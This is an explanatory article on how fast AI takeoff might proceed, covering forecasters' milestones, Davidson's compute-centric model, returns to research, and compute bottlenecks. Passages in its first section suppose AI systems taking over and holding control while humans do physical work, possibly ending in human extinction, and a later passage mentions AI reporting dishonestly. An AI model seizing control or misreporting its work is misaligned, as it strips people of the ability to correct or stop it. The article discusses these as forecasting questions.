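# How long from superhuman AI to runaway self-improvement, self-replicating factories and a one-year doubling of the economy

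## The four milestones and why their order matters

Takeoff is the period between AI that roughly matches human experts and AI that transforms the world. Some researchers expect it to last weeks or months, others expect decades, and many economists expect no change large enough to count as a takeoff. Its length would affect how much warning governments get and whether people are still in charge at the end.

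By late 2026 AI had overtaken the best people at some tasks and was still close to useless at others. In September OpenAI published an AI-found solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, point to that result as a sign that an explosion in capabilities is already under way. AI agents write much of the code at the leading AI companies, but people still steer the research. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, and edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. In 2026 she guessed there that AI agents without any human researchers would get badly stuck and that progress would stop within weeks, though she would not have been shocked to be wrong. Robots are further behind. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation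 from the same year, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee agree that at least thousands of humanoid robots exist, but that they cannot yet do much of what a person can.

Four further events could follow from here.

Rapid self-improvement means AI does the research that produces better AI, so each advance speeds up the next. The statistician I. J. Good named this an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. "Foom", slang for a version that takes weeks or hours, caught on through a blog debate in late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

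Self-replicating industry means AI plus enough chips, power stations, mines, factories and robots to maintain and expand itself with no human labour. Cotra's test, in a Planned Obsolescence essay on what she calls self-sufficient AI, is whether the AI systems could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The machines must already be in place, so an AI that could run a power station but has no robots there does not count.

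Loss of control is the point after which people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that hold decisive power. It might not show up in any statistics.

A one-year doubling of output means that gross world product, the world's inflation-adjusted GDP, doubles within twelve months.

### How the milestones come apart

A familiar story links all four milestones, though any of the links can fail. In that story, AI improves itself, the improved AI builds factories that build more factories, the economy doubles in a year, and people lose control at some point along the way.

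AI can improve itself rapidly even if physical production doesn't grow, because existing chips can be used to develop better algorithms. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes what eventually happens without robots. Once everyone has the equivalent of a hundred PhDs checking each tiny decision, one more AI chip earns less than it costs to make, and the expansion gradually stops.

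Industry could copy itself using AI no smarter than a person. If robots can do the work, doubling the number of robots and tools roughly doubles the output of goods, including new robots. That would speed up growth a great deal, but it might not double the economy in a year. 80,000 Hours cites a model from the research group Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 each raise growth to 30% a year, enough to double output about every two years and eight months.

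People could lose control to AI systems before self-replicating factories exist. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep robust control while people still did key physical jobs. Lee can picture a society in which an AI makes the high-level decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry them out. He thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes people would refuse. While AI systems still relied on human workers, they could not kill everyone without destroying themselves too. So human extinction caused by AI, unlike loss of control, depends on self-replicating industry. The factories could also come first, with people still firmly in charge of them. Cotra expects a push to automate physical production whether people or AI systems are in control.

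Economic output is only a rough indicator of technical progress. The world economy could double in a year without AI being self-sufficient in Cotra's strict sense, if people still filled some gaps in the production chain. Measured output could also fail to double despite enormous technical change. A commenter on a post by the interviewer Rob Wiblin gave the example of AI-generated video and art, which is vastly more plentiful than ten years ago but costs so little that it adds almost nothing to GDP.

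The order matters because it determines what warning people would get. If industry and output speed up first, people would have years of visible change in which to pass laws and test safeguards. If self-improvement and loss of control come first, people would get no warning from growth figures. 80,000 Hours accordingly pairs the faster scenarios with a sudden loss of control or concentration of power, and the slower ones, in which change builds over five to twenty years, with people gradually losing influence.

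The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* lists Yudkowsky and two former OpenAI researchers, Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, as all expecting an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky expects the world to look much the same until AI crosses a critical threshold, after which a single project dominates. Christiano expects large changes beforehand and no single winner. Kokotajlo also expects large changes beforehand, but thinks one project could still dominate.

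### Doubling times and growth that speeds up

Doubling times are easier to picture than growth rates. If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after ten years, from a start of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 1.01 |
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 19% | 4 years | 5.7 |
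| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

A common shortcut estimates the doubling time in years by dividing 0.69 by the growth rate. It is exact only when the rate compounds continuously, but it works well at 3%. At 100% annual growth, it gives about eight months instead of one year, because doubling in a year corresponds to a continuous rate of 69%.

Every row of the table assumes exponential growth, in which the rate is constant and each doubling takes as long as the one before. But growth can also feed on itself, so that the rate rises as the total rises and the doublings get shorter. Suppose an economy's first doubling takes four years. Growing about a thousandfold, which is ten doublings, takes forty years if every doubling takes four years, but just under eight if each takes half as long as the last.

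If the doubling time kept halving, from four years to two, then one, then a half and so on, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight years, and the quantity that is doubling would reach infinity on a definite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), doubts that anyone working on these models believes it would literally happen. A curve of this kind can describe a real process well across an enormous range, until some limit makes growth level off.

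Ord also describes a kind of growth that standard models leave out, which is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. Suppose successive doublings take four years, then two, then one and a third, then one, that is, four years divided by one, two, three, four and so on. Ten doublings take a little under twelve years, and the doubling time shrinks towards zero, but the total never reaches infinity at any date. If a quantity A grows at a speed proportional to A, growth is exponential. If the speed is proportional to any higher power of A, even A to the power 1.01, there is a singularity, meaning A becomes infinite at a finite date. A speed proportional to A log A gives the intermediate kind of growth Ord describes. So a forecast of "accelerating growth" doesn't specify how sharply growth accelerates, and two people who both make it may expect very different decades.

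### Agreeing about AI, disagreeing about the world

Ten years ago, people arguing over the danger from AI often disagreed about whether human-level AI was a century away or could come in twenty years. Today even people who think the danger is small often expect it within ten years, but they still disagree with the worried about nearly everything else. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra attributes this to a remaining disagreement about timing, now over what happens after powerful AI arrives. She suspects that many of the unworried expect powerful AI soon but think it will take a very long time to change the physical world.

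She proposes a question to make this explicit. If in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry and robotics, how many years' worth of progress, at the average pace of the past twenty years or so, would those fields make in one calendar year?

On what she calls the fast view, little changes outside the AI companies at first, because the early gains are in software. The resulting AI then creates, within months or even days, technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the feedback loop only closes once machines also do the physical work of making chips and everything needed to make them, so the acceleration is more gradual and outsiders see signs of it early. Even on this view, the world becomes unrecognisable within years. She suspects that most sceptics hold neither view and think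 AI will make research modestly faster or merely keep it from slowing down.

Quite a lot of policy depends on the answer. A country with a six-month lead in AI can probably impose its will on everyone else if that lead turns into a lead of centuries in weapons, but not if it only means six months' worth of slightly better weapons. Slowing AI down looks wise to someone who thinks it would give us a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before the technology of 2200 arrives, but looks like pure waste to someone who expects neither this century. People disagree about whether to speed AI up or slow it down partly because their forecasts are so different. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025, Cotra said that the accelerationists she finds reasonable tend to think AI's benefits will take 50 or 100 years to spread, and want to get that down to 35. People who are worried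 about AI expect an upheaval within five years, or one, or less, and want to stretch it to ten.

Wiblin, who conducted the interview, said thoughtful people's forecasts range from an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth to 1,000% a year or more. Cotra traces the disagreement to two simple readings of history. The first is that growth in the richest economies has stayed near 2% a year for a century or more, through electrification, television, computers and the internet, and AI is the next invention that will keep it there. The second starts much earlier, in 3000 BC, when the economy grew perhaps 0.1% a year. Growth rose because more people had more ideas, which produced more food, which supported more people. Machines that can build more machines would restart that loop.

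Each side can also dismiss the other's view. Those who expect little change have heard predictions of a boom with every new technology. Those who expect a lot of change have heard "bottlenecks" so often that they no longer count it as an argument. They say a particular bottleneck might bring growth down from some peak of 1,000%, but they see no reason it would hold growth to 2%.

Moll and Imas fit Cotra's description almost exactly. They call themselves extremely bullish on AI, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Their baseline is 4–5%, which would double the economy every 14 to 18 years. Lee also fits it. He would not be surprised if AI had the mental abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years, but his median for self-sufficient AI is 50 years, compared with Cotra's ten or less. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job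 losses from AI*, reported that even the fastest scenarios in a survey of technology workers, economists and forecasters raised growth only to levels last seen around the Second World War, far short of a doubling in a year. But according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Paul Krugman were among more than 200 signatories of a statement that AI could bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. The statement gave no dates.

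Cotra notes that some people who seem to agree about when powerful AI will arrive mean different things by it. On a 2024 panel she took part in, seven or eight of about ten speakers expected AI able to do everything humans can by 2030. Eight of the speakers then said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she pressed some of them, they said they had meant something much milder. Such people may not disagree with her about takeoff; they may just be measuring it from a weaker AI. Her claim that people who expect a faster takeoff worry more also rests on her own conversations, and she says she leans towards the faster side.

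Even so, the split she describes is real. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson, a researcher who models takeoff, distinguishes capabilities takeoff, the speed at which AI itself improves, from impact takeoff, the speed at which AI changes some part of the world. Bottlenecks and decisions about deployment slow impact takeoff much more than capabilities takeoff. Moll and Imas accept a fast capabilities takeoff but deny a fast impact takeoff, which is a consistent position. But growth figures measure impact, and loss of control may depend mostly on capabilities, so their forecast of 4–5% could be right for years and still offer little reassurance about who is in control.

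## When the clock starts

The time from superhuman AI to any of the four milestones depends on what counts as superhuman. People use the word for systems that win mathematics competitions, for systems that could replace a company's programmers or its whole research staff, and for systems that could do every desk job. The easiest of these may arrive years before the hardest. People also choose different endpoints. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six possible endpoints for a "timeline", including an AI system with some particular ability, a change in the physical world, the point of no return, and everybody's death.

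### Four starting lines

AI has already passed the easiest threshold, beating the best people at tests and at problems with checkable answers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel traces AI's progress in mathematics in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 they solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. That November the AI model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #196* (2026).

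None of this produced an AI that could do everything else people can do. In *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with the maker of the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, Patel recalls asking him three years earlier whether an AI that won Olympiad gold could do anything a person can. Sanderson expected it to be one more benchmark, and Patel now thinks that was right. Anyone who starts the clock at this milestone has been counting since about 2025, and each year without a takeoff makes theirs look slower.

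The Automated Coder is a stricter threshold. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach this point while its engineers were still doing valuable work, because the definition requires only that losing the AI would be worse for the company than losing the engineers.

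It is hard to tell from test scores how close this is. In April 2026, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder. He had assumed it would need to complete, 80% of the time, coding tasks that take a person three years. After seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he cut that to one year. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded that nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up a company's programmers.

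Besides programming, research involves choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Cotra counts AI research as fully automated once the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%, a figure she calls fairly arbitrary. The AI Futures Project uses a different test for a Superhuman AI Researcher. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a company has one when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI.

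A company could pass one test and fail the other. Suppose it makes 100 units of progress a year with people and AI together, 60 with AI alone, and 20 with the best people alone. It has a Superhuman AI Researcher, because 60 is more than 20. But it would make 40% less progress without its staff, so it hasn't fully automated research in Cotra's sense. Lifland and colleagues all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, mainly because of METR's findings about the pace of research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below half.

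The hardest of the four lines is AI that can do every remote job. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" will arrive before 2028. They describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work, and also as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Neither description requires robots, but they differ slightly, since an AI could replace most accountants without being better than the best one.

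Cotra now tries to avoid the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) because of this kind of loose wording. When some people said that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, she replied in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that it could not yet do a number of useful things people do, such as run a profitable vending machine. She thinks AI is still worse than people at learning on the job and at long-term memory, which would explain why it can beat experts at one-off tasks but fail at long, open-ended projects.

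### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra has since proposed a more systematic set of thresholds in Planned Obsolescence. She asks how much a sector's output would fall if all the people in it disappeared. In every major sector, the answer has always been 100%. If nobody could do farm work today, tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle and we would starve, just as medieval villagers would have.

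AI reaches adequacy when it can first produce something without people, even if very slowly and badly. It reaches parity when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would, and supremacy when removing the people would increase output.

Farming shows why parity and adequacy need separate definitions. Cotra expects that yields would fall by well over 90% if farmers had to give up their machines. Yet the machines are not adequate at farming, because they produce nothing without people. The losses from removing machines and from removing people add up to far more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

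Her example of supremacy is chess. To win as many games as possible per dollar, you would use computers with no human help. A person with a computer can still draw against a computer by letting the machine choose every move, but supporting that person costs money and doesn't improve the play.

Cotra thinks AI research and AI production will set the pace for all other sectors. By AI production, she means everything physical that goes into making and running AI, including chips, chip factories, the machines inside those factories, and power plants. Each of the two sectors has three thresholds, which makes six milestones in total.

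| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI agents alone make some progress, however slow. Cotra expects this within a couple of years, if it has not happened already. | Machines alone can just about keep making chips and power. |
| Parity | Losing the AI would slow research more than losing all the researchers. Her guess is a couple of years after research adequacy. | Losing the AI would cut production more than losing all the workers. |
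| Supremacy | Research would go faster without the researchers. Her guess is within a year of research parity. | Production would rise without the workers. |

Counted from 2026, those guesses imply research parity around 2030 and research supremacy around 2031. She allows only a year between the two because at parity AI companies would effectively have millions of researchers instead of thousands.

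On production, she argues that AI systems emerging from this process could learn new skills, including operating robots, mining and making semiconductors, from far less data than today's systems need. Reaching the three production thresholds would then mostly require putting AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Her median of ten years or less for self-sufficient AI is a rough guide to the timing, since AI can't be self-sufficient until production is at least adequate.

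These thresholds match the earlier lines quite well. An Automated Coder corresponds to parity in software engineering. Full automation of AI research, with its 25% limit, falls somewhere between parity and supremacy.

A drawback of the first threshold is that nobody may notice when AI crosses it. A company with barely adequate AI researchers would have no reason to send its human ones home to test whether the AI could replace them. Faster research is easier to observe. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra as writing in November 2026 that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. But that doesn't show that AI has crossed the first threshold, because AI can greatly speed up researchers whom it could not replace for a week.

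### Davidson's three years

The best-known attempt to quantify takeoff started the clock at another point, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. In a January 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from there to AI that could automate all of them. He weighted each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" meant that organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority. Cognitive tasks included the thinking in physical jobs such as plumbing.

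Davidson called the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% through one or two isolated successes such as driving, and by 50% it might already have transformed the world. At 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. That is a fifth of what was then spent on human labour, which was roughly half of the world economy of about $100 trillion.

He then estimated how long takeoff would last from how much more "effective compute" the more capable AI would need for training and how fast effective compute would grow. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. His best guess was that the more capable AI would need 10,000 times as much, though anything from ten times to 100 million times seemed plausible. If people simply kept spending more and improving chips and algorithms, effective compute would grow about tenfold every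 two years, and takeoff would take eight years.

Modeling investment and its bottlenecks more carefully raised the estimate to about twelve years. Letting AI do a growing share of the research lowered it to five. Davidson then ran the model many times, drawing each uncertain input from a range of values, and got a median of about three years. A tenth of the runs gave less than ten months, and another tenth gave more than twelve years. His personal estimate had the same median but a wider spread, from under four months to more than twenty years. He expected superintelligence less than a year after the finish.

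His results also show how much the starting point matters. The median time for AI to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% is three years for the whole economy, but 4.3 years for software and hardware research. The research period often starts earlier because the model allows for research being easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI might already be doing most of the research by the time it could do a fifth of all cognitive work.

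Some of the assumptions now look out of date. Davidson guessed that investors would recognise AI's potential in about 2034, and his median date for AI able to do all cognitive tasks was 2043. Within months of the report's publication, the blogger at Astral Codex Ten thought 2034 was much too late. Lifland and colleagues now think there may be an even chance of AI reaching a harder milestone before 2028. They also cite a newer toy model of Davidson's in which superintelligence arrives about a year after late 2026, if better software alone can drive an intelligence explosion.

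AI's abilities have also turned out to be more uneven than a single scale of effective compute suggests. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says AI is still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem, but Patel can't use it as a video editor. If AI learned to do AI research while its abilities were still this uneven, it could get most of the way to automating its own development before it could do 20% of the economy's cognitive work. Takeoff as Davidson measures it might then last only months, because much of the acceleration would happen before the clock started. Davidson allowed for this, and it was one of the main reasons some of his runs took less than a year.

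### From mathematics to AI research

How long it takes to get from the first line to the harder ones depends partly on whether superhuman mathematics leads to superhuman AI research. Patel thinks it does. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

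Patel accepts that AI has done best in the parts of mathematics where success is easy to check. He quotes Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them even less. The purpose of mathematics is to understand something, so the invention of group theory mattered more than the answer to any one puzzle. An AI company mainly wants to know which recipe trains a better model, so testing thousands of possible recipes would be worth far more to it than working through thousands of minor conjectures is to mathematics.

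Many mathematicians would agree with the first half of that. At a congress in July 2026, the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman predicted that AI would very soon be "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do. But according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, others there objected that solving open problems is only one purpose of mathematics.

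Patel's example from AI is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has argued to him that someone could have invented it two years earlier. Researchers already knew that attention, its central mechanism, helped a model pass information along long sequences and made training easier to spread across many processors. The remaining step was to combine existing ideas, which AI has been doing a lot in mathematics.

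Cindy Wu, a reader of Patel's essay, objected that someone first has to define what counts as progress. Wu thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't game, which also takes the right data. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Improvements also tend to carry over between uses. For example, a design invented for translation turned out to be good at generating images.

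On data, Patel partly agrees with Wu. In a study, he and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, found that better data explains more of the progress in the initial stage of training since 2019 than better model designs do. But most of the gains in data came from better filtering and from synthetic text, and machine-learning researchers can do that work without expertise in other fields.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are much less willing to generalize from checkable problems to other problems. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones, and they note that most tests of progress towards self-improvement use easily checked tasks. In their first trials of open-ended AI research,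 expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a similar gap in internal company data. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks had implied.

The rejected papers count against Patel's shortest dates, though perhaps not heavily, because an AI company can improve its models without persuading a reviewer. A bigger problem for Patel is that checking can be expensive. A computer can check a proof for very little money, but some ideas for training a model can be tested properly only in a large run on thousands of chips. A company can't try all of those ideas, so picking the good ones takes the kind of judgement that open-ended work requires. Nobody has a good figure for how much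 of AI research is like this. Epoch AI has divided the work into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each, but its researchers regard the list as a first attempt.

Both sides could be right about different milestones. Suppose AI did all the checkable work superbly while people still decided what was worth trying. Losing the AI might then slow progress more than losing the people, which is parity, and research would go much faster than it does today. But progress might still fall by half without the people, which exceeds Cotra's 25% limit for full automation. Patel makes a good case that parity will arrive soon. The chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe matters most for the step from parity to full automation, for which Cotra allows a year.

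People who expect the same events on the same dates can still give different lengths for takeoff if they start the clock at different events. Suppose Anna and Ben both expect an Automated Coder in January 2028, full automation of AI research in January 2031, AI that can do every remote job in January 2033, and superintelligence in January 2034. Both stop the clock at superintelligence. Anna starts it when AI can do every remote job, so she says takeoff will last one year. Ben starts it at the Automated Coder, so he says six. Anyone listening would think that Anna believes in fast takeoff and Ben doubts it, even though their forecasts are the same.

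## How AI research could speed itself up

In that example, Anna and Ben both expected three years between the full automation of AI research and superintelligence. Some other forecasters would say a few months, and others decades. They disagree mainly about how much advances in AI speed up further AI research.

### The loop on a fixed stock of chips

Suppose an AI company has automated all its research but can't get any more chips. Its automated researchers discover a better way to train models, which makes the software more efficient. The same chips can now run more automated researchers, or cleverer ones, which look for the next improvement. If progress keeps speeding up this way without extra chips, it is called a software-only intelligence explosion.

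A larger workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Each discovery adds to the workforce but also leaves harder problems behind. Progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

The usual measure of this is r, the returns to research, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If S is software efficiency and I is cumulative research effort, then S = I^r in suitable units.

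For S to double, I has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. The workforce also doubles each time, because the number of automated researchers that fit on the chips grows in proportion to S. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the last.

If r is 1.2, the next doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the last one, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.7, the next doubling takes 2.69 times as much work and 1.35 times as long. If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential.

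Small differences in r soon become enormous differences in software. Here is what the formula gives if the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Efficiency after 6 months, from a start of 1 | Efficiency after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times | 5 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 14 | 46 |
| 1 | the same | 64 | 4,096 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 590 | at the limit since the tenth month |
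| 3.6 | 0.61 times | at the limit since the third month | at the limit |

In the bottom two rows, the formula reaches a singularity within the year, but in practice r would fall below 1 as software neared its limits.

The formula also leaves out the time needed to put an improvement to use. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months. A workforce can't double every few weeks if each doubling requires a three-month training run. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) treats training time and the cost of experiments as two extra obstacles to a runaway loop, but suggests there may be ways around both.

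Companies can reduce the delay from retraining by improving a model after its main training, which is much quicker, or by training for less time. A one-month run uses a third of the computation of a three-month run on the same chips, which is a small loss if better algorithms have just made training ten times as efficient. Even so, when the AI Futures Project added training runs to its model of takeoff in August 2026, the modelled takeoff became somewhat slower and the very fastest cases became less likely.

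### How strong the loop might be

Researchers estimate r for an area of AI by comparing how much its software has improved with how much work went into it. If efficiency doubled six times while cumulative effort doubled five times, r is 1.2. Epoch AI's estimates for several areas range from 0.8 to 3.5.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adjusted figures like these to allow for other kinds of AI progress and arrived at a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Their definition fits the formula above. They count only thinking work as effort, not the chips used for experiments, and they convert every software gain into an equivalent number of extra researchers working in parallel.

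That range covers the whole table, from an eightfold improvement in a year to software that reaches its limits within three months. Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50% chance that the software loop would speed up by itself, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation and war.

Progress could be very fast even if r is below 1. If r is 0.7, the software in the table becomes 46 times as efficient in a year, though most of the doublings come early. Automating research would suddenly speed up progress, and r determines whether it then accelerates or slows. Davidson and colleagues would call the initial speed-up alone an intelligence explosion if it were large enough.

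The more inefficient today's software is, the further the loop could run. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software improvements alone could multiply effective compute by about ten trillion (13 orders of magnitude) before reaching their limits. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced an advance about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At that rate, the estimate leaves room for about four more such advances.

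The figure of 13 is a rough estimate based on interviews in which people suggested how AI might become more efficient than the human brain and guessed the size of each gain. In comments on Davidson and Houlden's paper, one of its authors called these estimates especially speculative. He accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than in their simulations, and that a wider range would make really dramatic explosions more likely.

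With those inputs, Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that software improvements would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would produce more than ten. A year of progress here means the progress made in a year at the recent pace, including the contribution from additional chips.

Ege Erdil, a researcher who used to work at Epoch AI, doubts that AI can progress by many orders of magnitude on a fixed stock of compute and data. The history behind the estimates of r partly supports him. While software was improving, companies were also buying far more chips and collecting far more data, so nobody has observed how quickly software improves when both stay fixed. Bigger experiments may explain some of the progress that seems to come from clever researchers.

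### Why experiments could hold it back

Testing ideas takes chips as well as researchers. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers and the same number of chips, each researcher would get a thousandth as much computing power for experiments as before. Most of the new researchers would spend their time waiting for chips, or thinking about experiments they couldn't run.

A related worry is that the slowest task limits the whole project. If AI does half the work instantly and people do the other half at the usual speed, the project goes only twice as fast. With 90% automated it goes ten times as fast, and with 99% a hundred times. By Amdahl's law, the speed-up is 1/(1−f), where f is the automated fraction.

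Thomas Kwa put both constraints into a deliberately simple forecast, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026 after about 15 hours of work. It has eight parameters. AI never quite automates all research, people remain the slow part of whatever is left, and the output of research depends on both labour and compute:

research output = labour^α × compute^ζ

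Kwa's ranges for the exponents are educated guesses. At their midpoints, α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69. With these values, doubling labour alone raises research output by only 16%, whereas doubling both labour and compute raises it by 87%. The hundredfold gain in labour from 99% automation makes research only 2.6 times as fast if compute stays the same.

Kwa didn't design his model to describe a loop without people, but it can be used to show why the value of r matters. A separate parameter sets how quickly software improvements get harder to find. If we take the midpoint of that as well, r would be about 1.4 if labour and compute grew together, and about 0.33 if only labour grew. With an r of 0.33, each doubling takes roughly four times as long as the last, and the loop soon fizzles out. The outcome therefore depends quite a lot on how we divide the credit for past progress between researchers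 and the chips they experimented on, which the historical record doesn't settle.

He still forecasts dramatic progress because he assumes that companies keep adding chips. His median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times its present level, and in most simulations software is between a thousand and ten million times as efficient. Growth in compute contributes more to research output than growth in labour. Kwa suspects that any reasonable model would have superhuman AI researchers arriving before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. Someone who doubts the software loop can therefore still expect extremely powerful AI within ten years, provided the chip supply keeps growing.

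The most concrete reply to the compute objection is that better research taste would let a company get more out of each experiment, even if chips limit how many it can run. Research taste is the skill of choosing which questions to pursue, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Lifland estimates that the best human researchers get about four times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. Automated researchers with top human taste would therefore gain more from the same chips than Kwa's hundredfold increase in labour would bring, and nobody knows how far beyond the best humans taste can go. Kwa leaves superhuman taste out of his model and says takeoff could therefore be faster than it predicts.

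Companies could also change what they work on. With almost unlimited labour, they would favour research that needs a lot of thought but few chips, such as rewriting inefficient code. More efficient software also reduces the compute that small experiments need. That helps less if the important ideas only prove useful in very large models, a possibility Davidson (2026) takes seriously in *Updates from METR report*. If many of the best algorithms emerge only at new scales, a company with a fixed stock of chips might never find them.

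Davidson wrote that piece after METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, while training compute grew no faster than before. He concludes that the most extreme version of the compute objection, in which extra research labour barely helps, is probably wrong. But a doubling doesn't rule out the moderate version he finds more plausible, in which compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks in the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Davidson became only slightly more optimistic about this part of the loop and thinks an intelligence explosion "could still go either way".

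The slowest-task objection is weaker once AI can do all the research, because no human work is left to slow it down. Training runs and experiments would still take time, and people might insist on checking the work. Halstead suggests that trustworthiness could become the limit if AI improves faster at technical work than at reasoning soundly and reporting honestly. He gives a 25% chance that unforeseen steps that must happen in sequence would stretch takeoff to at least six months.

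### Better chips and more chips

If a shortage of compute stops the software loop, AI could still help make more compute. Davidson and colleagues distinguish two further loops. In one, AI does the design and research work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. In the other, AI and robots do the physical work, from mining the raw materials to building and running the chip factories.

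| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress speeds up, with any earlier loops also running | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | 13 orders of magnitude |
| Chip design | Many months to adapt factories and print enough new chips | About 75% | 6 more |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 90% | 5 more, plus another 9 with all the sun's energy |

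They expect AI to automate software research first, then chip design, then chip making. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Chip designers rely on specialised knowledge that passes from master to apprentice, mostly outside the AI companies, and they have to test their ideas on physical objects. Making chips also requires advanced robots.

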